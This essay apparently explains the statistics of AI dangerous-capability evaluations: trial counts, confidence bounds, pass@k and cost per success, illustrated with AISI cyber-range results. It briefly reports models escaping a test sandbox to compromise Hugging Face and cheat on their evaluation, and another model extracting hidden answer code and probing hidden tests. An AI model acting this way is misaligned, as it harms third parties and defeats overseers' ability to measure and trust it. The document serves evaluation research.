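# How many trials it takes to tell a dangerous AI capability from luck when models keep changing

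## What is counted, and which success rate would matter

Companies that build the most capable AI models and a few government institutes test these models for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm. They worry mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways people cannot easily stop. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual methods, which include question sets, tasks that a model carries out with tools, and controlled studies in which novices attempt part of a harmful process with and without a model's help. Developers use the results to decide on safeguards and further development.

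Language models produce different output each time they run on the same task, so evaluators run them several times and count the successes. Runs on hard tasks are slow and expensive, so evaluators often do only five, ten or fifteen. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a typical example in April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI tested the model, made by Anthropic, on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take humans an estimated 20 hours. The model was the first to finish the whole attack, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

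### Trials, versions and capabilities

Each of those ten attempts is a trial, or run, meaning one independent attempt by a model at a task from a fresh start. The evaluator scores each run as a success or a failure, so a run that stalls at step 31 of 32 is a failure. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across its ten runs, which is useful to know but does not affect the count of successes.

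The success rate is the probability that one trial succeeds, for a stated model version, task, set of tools and budget. This probability is fixed but unknown, and 3 successes out of 10 trials is an estimate of it. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and expects that a larger budget would have raised performance further, so the estimate applies only to that budget.

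A version, or checkpoint, is one fixed state of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A later state is a different version, even if the product name stays the same. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. By then, the April figure described an outdated version of the model.

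A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to do it. Nobody can observe it directly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. Elicitation tries to close that gap by drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, a bigger token budget or extra training. Safety training makes this harder, since a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore considers it good practice to keep models that refuse less and are used only for assessment.

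Propensity is how often a model does something harmful that nobody asked it to do, over a stated set of situations. Either propensity or capability can be high while the other is low. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what a malicious user wants. It also describes an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July 2026, in which models under a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That required both the skill to exploit an unknown flaw and a tendency to use that skill unasked. The definition specifies a set of situations because, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* notes, a single propensity score changes with the mix of situations in the benchmark.

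A threshold is a level of capability or risk that a developer or regulator has said will trigger action. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold is to find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. That wording doesn't include a success rate, so someone has to translate it into tasks and rates before ten runs can provide evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold.

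### How luck enters

Suppose a model has a true success rate of 10 percent on some task, and an evaluator runs it ten times. Each run fails with probability 0.9, so all ten would fail in 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of such tests. The evaluator would see one success 39 percent of the time, two successes 19 percent, and three or more 7 percent. The evaluator could therefore report "no successes observed" or "succeeds almost a third of the time" for the same model on the same task.

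The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used almost exactly this test. It counted an autonomy task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 10 tries. Anthropic reasoned that a model that passes 10 percent of the time can probably be improved to a much higher rate without much trouble. That is a sensible reason to choose 10 percent, and Anthropic chose it before testing. But ten tries are too few to detect such a model reliably, because it would fail all ten tries at any one task 35 percent of the time. Cost probably influenced the choice of ten tries. The policy allowed roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt, so ten tries at each of its five sample tasks could have cost up to $50,000 for a single version of a model. Anthropic has since replaced that text. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a comprehensive rewrite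 in February 2026 and a version 3.3 in May.

### Four claims that trials can support

Evaluators use trials to support four different claims, and a number of trials that is plenty for one claim can be far too small for another.

The simplest claim is that the model can do the task at all, and one genuine success is enough to show it. An evaluator who repeats the task until the model succeeds will need ten runs on average if the model succeeds 10 percent of the time, and a hundred if it succeeds 1 percent of the time. AISI needed only one of its three completed attacks on The Last Ones to support this claim.

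Showing that the success rate exceeds some level, say 10 percent, takes more evidence, because a model below that level can succeed by luck. A model with a true rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten runs. The number of trials needed depends on how far the true rate is above the level. If a model nearly always succeeds, two runs are enough to show that its rate exceeds 10 percent, since a model at 10 percent would succeed in both only 1 percent of the time. A model with a true rate of 15 percent may need a few hundred runs to show the same thing.

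Safety decisions often depend on the opposite claim, that the success rate is below some level. To support it, the evaluator needs enough failures that a model at that level would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. At the customary 95 percent confidence, it takes about 29 straight failures to rule out a rate of 10 percent and about 300 to rule out 1 percent, though no number of failures can show that the rate is zero. Developers have started to say openly that they cannot make claims of this kind. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote of Astra, a model it had not yet released, that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Anthropic said in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. More trials would only partly help with the difficulty Anthropic described.

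The last claim is that the rate has changed since the previous version. Luck affects both counts in this comparison. Mythos Preview went from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 on The Last Ones, but a single unchanged model with a 45 percent success rate would produce two sets of ten that differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The newly solved Cooling Tower gave AISI better evidence of a change. Very large differences take few runs to detect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that the two newer OpenAI models beat its hardest simulated network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

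### Choosing the rate before the test

Three of these claims include a level or a difference, which someone should pick before the test. An evaluator who picks the level after seeing the count can nearly always find one that the count satisfies.

For misuse, the natural place to start is the number of attempts the attacker gets. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

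1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Machine-learning researchers call this quantity pass@k. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use it in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* to forecast rare behaviour at large scale from a small number of samples. With a 1 percent success rate per attempt, pass@k is 63 percent for 100 attempts and 95 percent for about 300. The table applies pass@k to several success rates.

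| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance that a ten-run test shows no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 35% |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 60% |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 99% |

The last column uses the same formula as the others, because an evaluator with *k* runs has the same chance of seeing a success as an attacker with *k* attempts under the same conditions. A ten-run test is therefore a fair simulation of an attacker who will try ten times, but a poor simulation of one who will try three hundred times. The gap between the evaluator's chance of seeing a success and that attacker's chance of getting one is widest at low success rates, where a developer would most like to be reassured.

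Suppose an attacker could make *k* attempts, and an overall chance of success of *q* would be unacceptable. Solving the formula for the per-attempt success rate then gives the rate that matters, 1 − (1 − *q*)^(1/*k*). If *q* is 10 percent, that rate is about 0.1 percent for 100 attempts and about 2 percent for five. Ruling out the lower rate takes about twenty times as many runs.

The same arithmetic applies to propensity, except that every ordinary interaction counts as an attempt, even if nobody is trying to produce the harmful act. Kazdan and colleagues observe that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day. At a billion a day, a harmful act that occurs once in a million interactions happens a thousand times a day.

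The formula assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Real attackers may not fit that assumption, and could do better or worse than the formula predicts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones, such as repairing code after reading its error messages or adjusting a prompt after a refusal, so an attacker who learns from failure could well do better. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the curve is an upper bound when attempts are correlated, and that a model cannot solve some problems however many samples it gets.

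The formula applies to the success rate on a single task, not the average rate over a set of tasks. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, ran an open model on a set of real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9 percent of them with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250 attempts per bug. If every bug had had a 15.9 percent chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts per bug would have fixed practically all of them. But some bugs were much easier than the average, and others were close to impossible.

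### What a success costs

Money usually limits how many attempts an attacker can make. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, therefore argues that evaluators should report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. This is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If each run costs $1 and one in a hundred works, a success costs $100 on average, which many criminals can afford.

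Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. On a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7 percent of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success. The second challenge cost more per success even though the model succeeded at it more often. Irregular thinks evaluators should treat both as practically solved, since the remaining barrier is the price of trying again.

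The measure also captures changes that a success rate misses. If a new model is no more skilled than the last but a hundred times cheaper, an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000. The measure also helps evaluators interpret failures, because failing a task after $10,000 of attempts is much stronger evidence of a limit than giving up after $2.

But the expected cost is an average, so an attacker who spends that much may still fail. With $1,000 to spend on the network challenge, an attacker could afford 24 full runs and would have a 64 percent chance of success. A 95 percent chance would take about 71 runs, or roughly $2,850. The estimate is also unreliable if it rests on few successes. Irregular does not give the number of runs behind its two figures, but one success in 24 runs would produce a rate of 4.16 percent. If that was the count, a second success would have halved the expected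 cost to about $480, and if the one successful run had failed, there would have been no finite estimate.

Irregular applies the argument to attackers with modest resources who can try many targets, or the same one repeatedly, and who lose little when an attempt fails. It does not fit a state team going after one well-guarded system, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders or permanently close the way in. For that team, *k* may be one or two whatever the budget, so it needs a high chance of success within very few tries. A skilled group with its own tooling may pay less per run than the evaluator did, and an amateur who cannot reproduce the evaluator's setup will pay more. Test networks are also easier to attack than most real ones. AISI notes that The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

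Repeated attempts help only an attacker who can tell which one worked. This is mostly possible with computer break-ins, because the attacker either has access to the machine or does not. For tasks without an automatic check, *Large Language Monkeys* found that common ways of picking an answer, such as taking a majority vote, stopped improving after several hundred samples. Biology seems the clearest case where this would limit an attacker. Someone with 300 machine-written laboratory protocols, only one of them sound, has no easy way to find it, and each wrong choice uses up materials and time. The repeated-attempts formula would overstate the danger in biology unless the attacker has enough expertise to screen the protocols.

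### False alarms, misses and rare successes

A test can raise a false alarm by finding a capability the model lacks, or it can miss one the model has. Anthropic's 2023 rule shows how these two errors trade off. A model met the policy's threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks, which means at least three of the five sample tasks. Suppose 10 percent is the success rate that matters, a model has the same rate on all five tasks, and all runs are independent. A model at exactly 10 percent would then meet the threshold 77 percent of the time, leaving a 23 percent chance of a miss. A model at 5 percent would meet it 32 percent of the time, and a model at 1 percent would meet it less than once in a hundred tests.

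More tries under the same rule would not have fixed this, because succeeding "at least once" gets easier as the number of tries goes up. With 30 tries per task, a model that succeeds on 10 percent of tries would fail a given task only 4 percent of the time, but a model that succeeds on 5 percent would still pass it 79 percent of the time. To reduce both errors, an evaluator has to add runs and raise the number of successes required to pass.

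Most people in the field consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may lean towards sending too many models for further testing, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test, and it warns that a negative result may reflect statistical noise. Anthropic built the same preference into its 2023 policy by setting its tests to trigger slightly below the level of real concern. But under that policy, a false alarm could have halted a training run until the company had the next level of security in place.

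One success in a long series of failures can matter more than the average. A single real success shows that a model can do a task, whereas ten failures are compatible with anything from no ability to a fair amount of it. An average success rate measures reliability and can hide how many tasks the model can do at all. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model had an average success rate of 59 percent on a set of 10 long attack scenarios, but it succeeded at least once on 9 of them.

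The gap can be wider when attempts are automated and take little effort. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated search for ways to get harmful responses out of a model, and counts both how many attempts worked and how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. In areas including cybersecurity and influence operations, individual attempts rarely worked, so the success rate per attempt would have made the model look close to unbreakable, even though a persistent search could still find an attempt that worked in most scenarios.

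Scoring has to be accurate when one success decides the matter, because a single spurious success can produce the wrong conclusion. Models sometimes pass for the wrong reasons. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 obtained information there that helped them cheat on their evaluation. An evaluator who counted the resulting passes would have credited them with solving the assigned problems and might have overlooked the break-in, which was more alarming. Reading the full record of every successful run takes little time when there are only one or two, and for a claim that rests on a rare success it is probably worth more than another ten trials.

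## How many trials a claim of presence or absence needs

### When every trial fails

An evaluator who has seen *n* failures and no successes can use the formula for repeated failure, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to ask how high the success rate *p* could be before such a result became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound, which is the highest success rate still compatible with the results at 95 percent confidence:

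upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Ten failures give an upper bound of 26 percent, twenty give 14 percent, and a hundred give 3 percent.

A 95 percent bound means that if a model's true rate were above it, the model would have less than a 5 percent chance of failing every trial. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that this model's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

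You can estimate the upper bound without a calculator as roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical research in the 1983 article *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* The estimate is slightly high when *n* is small. For ten failures it is 30 percent, while the exact answer is 26 percent. By 30 failures the gap is half a percentage point.

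Solving for *n* instead gives the number of trials to plan for. The last column of the table allows for one success in those trials.

| Success rate to rule out | Trials needed with no successes | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These numbers are minimums, and they assume that the model never succeeds during the test. A model with an acceptable success rate can still succeed occasionally. If the limit is 1 percent and the model's true rate is 0.5 percent, it will get through 299 trials without a success only 22 percent of the time. Even a model at 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, will do so only 74 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the evaluator has run 299 trials and still can't claim that the model's rate is below the limit.

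Planning for 473 trials and allowing one success raises that 74 percent chance of passing to 92 percent. The model at 0.5 percent needs around 1,900 trials, with up to 12 successes allowed, to have an 80 percent chance of passing. The evaluator has to choose the rule in advance. An evaluator who plans 299 trials but extends the test to 473 if there is one success will clear a model at exactly 1 percent about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

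Published claims of absence often rest on too few trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a one-sided hypothesis test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assume that the model's success rate is at or above the threshold, and the evaluator may declare the capability absent only if the results reject that assumption. They applied this standard to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning that the tests had little chance of supporting a conclusion of absence even if it was true. A test with fewer than 29 trials, for example, cannot rule out a 10 percent success rate even if the model fails every trial. The paper also presents a sequential test, which can reduce the number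 of trials needed, and derives corrections for evaluators who test many capabilities at once.

Those corrections can add a lot of trials. Suppose a model has ten separate capabilities, each with a true rate exactly at its limit, and the test for each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly clearing the model. The chance that at least one test wrongly clears it is 40 percent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each test has to meet a 0.5 percent standard. Ruling out a 1 percent rate then takes 528 clean trials instead of 299. An evaluator needs this correction if someone will act on each clearance separately, for example by dropping the safeguards for that one area. A single verdict that clears the model only if all ten tests come out clean doesn't need it, because a model with any capability at its limit would pass the test for that capability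 at most 5 percent of the time.

### When some trials succeed

The same reasoning works for any count of successes. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the standard method in 1934. For *k* successes in *n* trials, the upper bound is the success rate at which *k* or fewer successes would occur 5 percent of the time, and the lower bound is the rate at which *k* or more would occur that often. With no successes, the formula above gives the upper bound. With *n* successes out of *n*, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/*n*).

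Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the true probabilities of each count. The more familiar error bar, based on the bell curve, fails badly in small tests. After ten failures in ten trials, its width is zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the model can never succeed. The Clopper-Pearson bounds tend to be a little too cautious instead.

For Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones, the lower bound is 8.7 percent and the upper bound is 61 percent, each at 95 percent confidence by itself. An evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence in both together has to widen the range to between 6.7 and 65 percent. So despite an observed rate of 30 percent, AISI's ten runs do not quite show that the true rate was above 10 percent. Showing that would have taken 4 successes in 10 runs, 5 in 20 or 16 in 100. The main benefit of more runs for a claim of this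 kind is that the share of successes needed falls, here from 40 percent with 10 runs to 16 percent with 100.

### Zero Energy

AISI's December 2026 results illustrate the bounds when a model never fails. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated IT network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

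Twelve successes in 12 runs give a lower bound of 78 percent on the true success rate. A model with a true rate of 50 percent would produce that result about once in 4,000 tests. One success would have been enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network at all. The other eleven show that it does so reliably, which matters to an attacker who would get only one or two tries.

GPT-6 Astra's lower bound depends on how its unfinished run is counted. Leaving the run out gives 11 of 11 and a lower bound of 76 percent, while counting it as a failure gives 11 of 12 and 66 percent. Leaving it out is right if the fault had nothing to do with how the run was going, and *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes the problem as unrelated. But even a fault the model didn't cause can bias the count, because long runs give the infrastructure more time to break,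 and runs may be long because the model is struggling. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra's successful runs and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's. One lost run is too little evidence to show this bias here, but an evaluator should suspect it when several of the slowest runs are lost.

The safest practice is probably to report both counts and base the claim on the more cautious one. For a claim that the model succeeds often, a lost run should count as a failure. For a claim that it rarely succeeds, a lost run should count as a success. If one run in 300 is lost and the other 299 fail, counting the lost run as a success raises the upper bound from 1 percent to 1.6 percent. It is better to replace the lost run, as long as the evaluator wrote down beforehand which faults justify a replacement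 and applies that rule without looking at how far the model had got.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is harder to use. EconoTimes calls it the control model and reports that it failed every test, but doesn't say how many tests there were, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on its success rate. Twelve failures would be consistent with success rates of up to 22 percent, five with up to 45 percent and three with up to 63 percent. AISI also noted, according to Thesis9, that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Any bound would apply only to the time, tokens and prompts that AISI used.

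A setup error further complicates the claim, because it gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a way through a network with no planted route. The runs tested this for an attacker who already has some access.

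The probability that an outsider succeeds is the probability of getting that access multiplied by the probability of finishing the attack from there. The 78 percent bound applies only to the second probability. If GPT-6.2 Astra could get a foothold one time in ten, the bound for the whole attack would be about 8 percent. If it could never get one, the attack would never succeed. More runs with the same error would not have helped, because every run would have started from the same place. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

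The error instead makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failures slightly more informative, because the model failed despite a head start. In general, a mistake that makes a task easier weakens claims that a model can do it and strengthens claims that it can't.

The error does not much weaken AISI's conclusion that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. The criterion concerns what a model can do and sets no success rate, so a single success would support the rating. It is unclear whether an attack from an assumed foothold counts as "start to finish", and more trials would not settle that.

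Nobody runs tests like this hundreds of times because they are expensive and slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, the 299 runs needed to rule out a 1 percent success rate for some other model would cost about $50,000, and ruling out 0.1 percent would cost about $500,000. At 15.4 hours each, the 299 runs would take more than six months if AISI ran them one after another.

### How much a clean result should change anyone's mind

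Single-prompt tests take far fewer resources, so evaluators can run hundreds or thousands of trials. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight widely used test suites and asks what a clean result on each, with no harmful output in response to any prompt, would establish. Kaur calls a clean result a false certification if the model in fact produces harmful outputs at a given rate *p*. The probability of a false certification is again (1 − *p*)^*n*, with each prompt counting as a trial. The table applies the formula to five of the suites.

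| Test suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean result | False certification at a 1% harm rate | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4% | 73% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 2% | 67% | 96% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |

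Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to keep false certification below 5 percent at a harm rate of 1 percent, but none has the 2,995 needed at 0.1 percent. The table compares only the suites' sizes, not what they test. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench is a set of multiple-choice questions. Kaur also assumed the harm rates, so the figures describe what each suite could detect, not how any particular model behaves.

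False certification tells an evaluator how often a dangerous model would pass. To know what a pass means, the evaluator also has to know how often an acceptable model would pass. Kaur combines the two in a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. If the dangerous model has harm rate *p*₁ and the acceptable one has *p*₀, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

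[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety.

Kaur's main example compares a harm rate of 0.1 percent with one of 0.05 percent, a halving of the kind that safety reports often claim. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44 percent chance. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent instead, the same result lowers that chance to about 7 percent.

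This standard is stricter than the one behind the table of trials. A clean result in 299 trials rules out a 1 percent rate at 95 percent confidence, but it favours 0.5 percent over 1 percent by a factor of only 4.5, because a model at 0.5 percent would usually have produced a harmful output too. Kaur calculates that a factor of 10 takes 458 clean trials and a factor of 100 takes 915. If the alternative is a model that never produces the harm, 299 clean trials favour it over the 1 percent rate by a factor of about 20. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on which two rates the evaluator compares, and readers can't judge it if a report names only one.

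#### A clean result against a single failure

Kaur shows that one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result only when the harm is rare, although critics of safety tests often assume that it outweighs any number of harmless outputs. In the comparison of 0.1 with 0.05 percent, one harmful output among 520 prompts raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean result lowers them by a factor of 1.3. At higher rates, the clean result is the stronger evidence. When one hypothesised rate is twice the other, the two results carry equal evidence if the higher rate is about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. That is 0.13 percent for 520 prompts and about 0.0007 percent for 100,000.

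Kaur reports that, at a harm rate of 1 percent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single harmful output, measured on a logarithmic scale. But at that rate both results are evidence of safety. A model with a 1 percent rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so only one suggests a lower rate. A single harmful output is evidence of danger only when the higher of the two rates being compared is below about 0.27 percent.

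The same arithmetic applies to the short tests that evaluators use for hard tasks. With ten runs, the two results carry equal evidence at a success rate of about 7 percent. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model succeeds 10 percent or 5 percent of the time. Ten failures lower the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.7, and one success in ten raises them by a factor of 1.2. If the two rates were equally likely at the start, the probability of the higher rate is 37 percent after ten failures and 55 percent after one success. The ten runs may have taken days, and either result leaves the evaluator unsure which rate is right.

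#### Where more trials stop helping

Kaur also considers a budget capped at 100,000 independent trials. Within that limit, a clean result can't favour the safer of two hypotheses by even a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well. But for harms that might be, Kaur thinks the field should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for bigger test suites.

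Making each trial more informative is one way around this limit. Kaur's example is a campaign in which a skilled attacker keeps adjusting the approach. If the campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and only 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign lowers the odds of danger by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts with success rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 trials without a success to lower the odds as much. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the attacker sends a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones.

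A failed campaign can be weak evidence that a model is acceptable, even if the campaign has a high success rate against dangerous models. If it would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than one was before. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring the success rate against dangerous models requires a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Measuring the rate against acceptable models requires a model known to be acceptable.

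Developers rarely publish enough for anyone else to do these calculations. Kaur looked through nine public reports on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials.

### When one success is enough

These comparisons all concern how often something happens. One success is enough to show that a model can do a task at all, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats it as conclusive proof. The paper counts the result as a lower bound, since the system may be able to do more. The success proves only that the model can do the tested task and doesn't establish how far that ability carries over to real conditions.

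That holds only if the success was genuine. According to Kaur, if the procedure would report a success with probability *e* from a model that can't do the task, a reported success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by up to 1/*e*. If *e* is 1 percent, the factor is up to 100, which would convince most people.

But *e* is the chance of at least one false success in the whole test, so it grows with every trial. Suppose an automatic scorer wrongly passes 1 percent of failed runs. For a model that can never do the task, *e* is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, over 100 trials, and the factor of 100 shrinks to less than 1.6. Over 299 trials, *e* reaches 95 percent.

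An unchecked success is then only weak evidence of capability. For example, an evaluator might believe there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a true success rate of 1 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it can't do the task at all. The scorer then reports at least one success in 100 trials. A capable model would produce that result 87 percent of the time and an incapable one 63 percent of the time, so the evaluator's belief that the model is capable should rise to only 13 percent.

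The same scorer makes it almost impossible to show that a capability is absent. A model that never succeeds will appear to succeed 1 percent of the time, so the evaluator can't use the raw scores to rule out a true success rate of 1 percent. Running more trials only measures the scorer's error rate more precisely.

Evaluators can fix most of this by reading the transcripts (the full records) of the runs that the scorer passed, which in this example would be about one run per hundred trials. If they catch 19 out of 20 false successes, the chance that one survives in 100 trials falls from 63 percent to about 5 percent. Some tasks allow an even better check. If the task is to write a working exploit, for example, evaluators can run the exploit against a fresh copy of the target. Running the model again is a poor substitute, because a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time will need another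 hundred trials, on average, to repeat a genuine success.

A 1 percent error rate may be optimistic for current models, because they can look for ways to fool the scorer. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR reported that its measurement of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts. Such errors don't occur randomly at a fixed rate, because a model that finds a flaw in a task may exploit it in run after run. A long row of successes therefore doesn't rule them out.

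Scorers also mark real successes as failures. If a scorer misses half of them, a model with a true success rate of 1 percent will appear to succeed only 0.5 percent of the time, and ruling out the 1 percent rate will take 598 trials with no recorded success instead of 299. Checking for this means reading failed runs. These usually far outnumber successes, but a random sample will show whether the scorer is missing many successes and whether some "failures" were refusals or broken tools. For a claim of absence, these transcripts matter most because there are no recorded successes to read.

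## When runs and tasks are not independent

The bounds so far apply to repeated runs of a single task. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy count as 12 trials because the claim concerns that one network. But evaluators often run a model on several tasks to support a claim about tasks of that kind, such as attacks on company networks in general. Repeated runs of one task are then weaker evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks, because they all share whatever makes that task easy or hard.

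Suppose an evaluator runs a model 20 times on each of five hacking tasks. The model succeeds in every run of two tasks and fails every run of the other three, for 40 successes in 100 runs. Treating these as 100 independent trials gives a Clopper-Pearson range of 30 to 50 percent. But a single run of each task would have produced the same score. To estimate the success rate on hacking tasks in general, the evaluator has only five observations, two of them successes, which give a range of 5 to 85 percent.

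### Which variation more runs can reduce

The average score varies for two reasons. The tasks differ in difficulty, so another set of five would give another average, and the model doesn't always get the same result on the same task. If there are *n* tasks with *m* runs each, the variance of the average score is

σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nm*)

where σ_b² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of one task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both.

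In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, works through a case in which a model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between runs of the same question is then twice the variance between questions. Running every question twice cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also warns against making runs agree by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it changes the model under test, and in a true/false version of this example it triples the variance between questions.

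The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. At ρ = 0, all tasks are equally hard, and repeating a task adds as much information as running a new one. At ρ = 1, the model always succeeds or always fails at any given task, so repeats add nothing. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured ρ by running models up to 64 times per question. They found values of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents.

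The correlation also depends on the model. On GAIA's hardest level, ρ was 0.30 for GPT-4o with search and 0.63 for GPT-5 with search. A value from an older model is useful for planning a test, but the evaluator should estimate ρ again from the new results.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household or village. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

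1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

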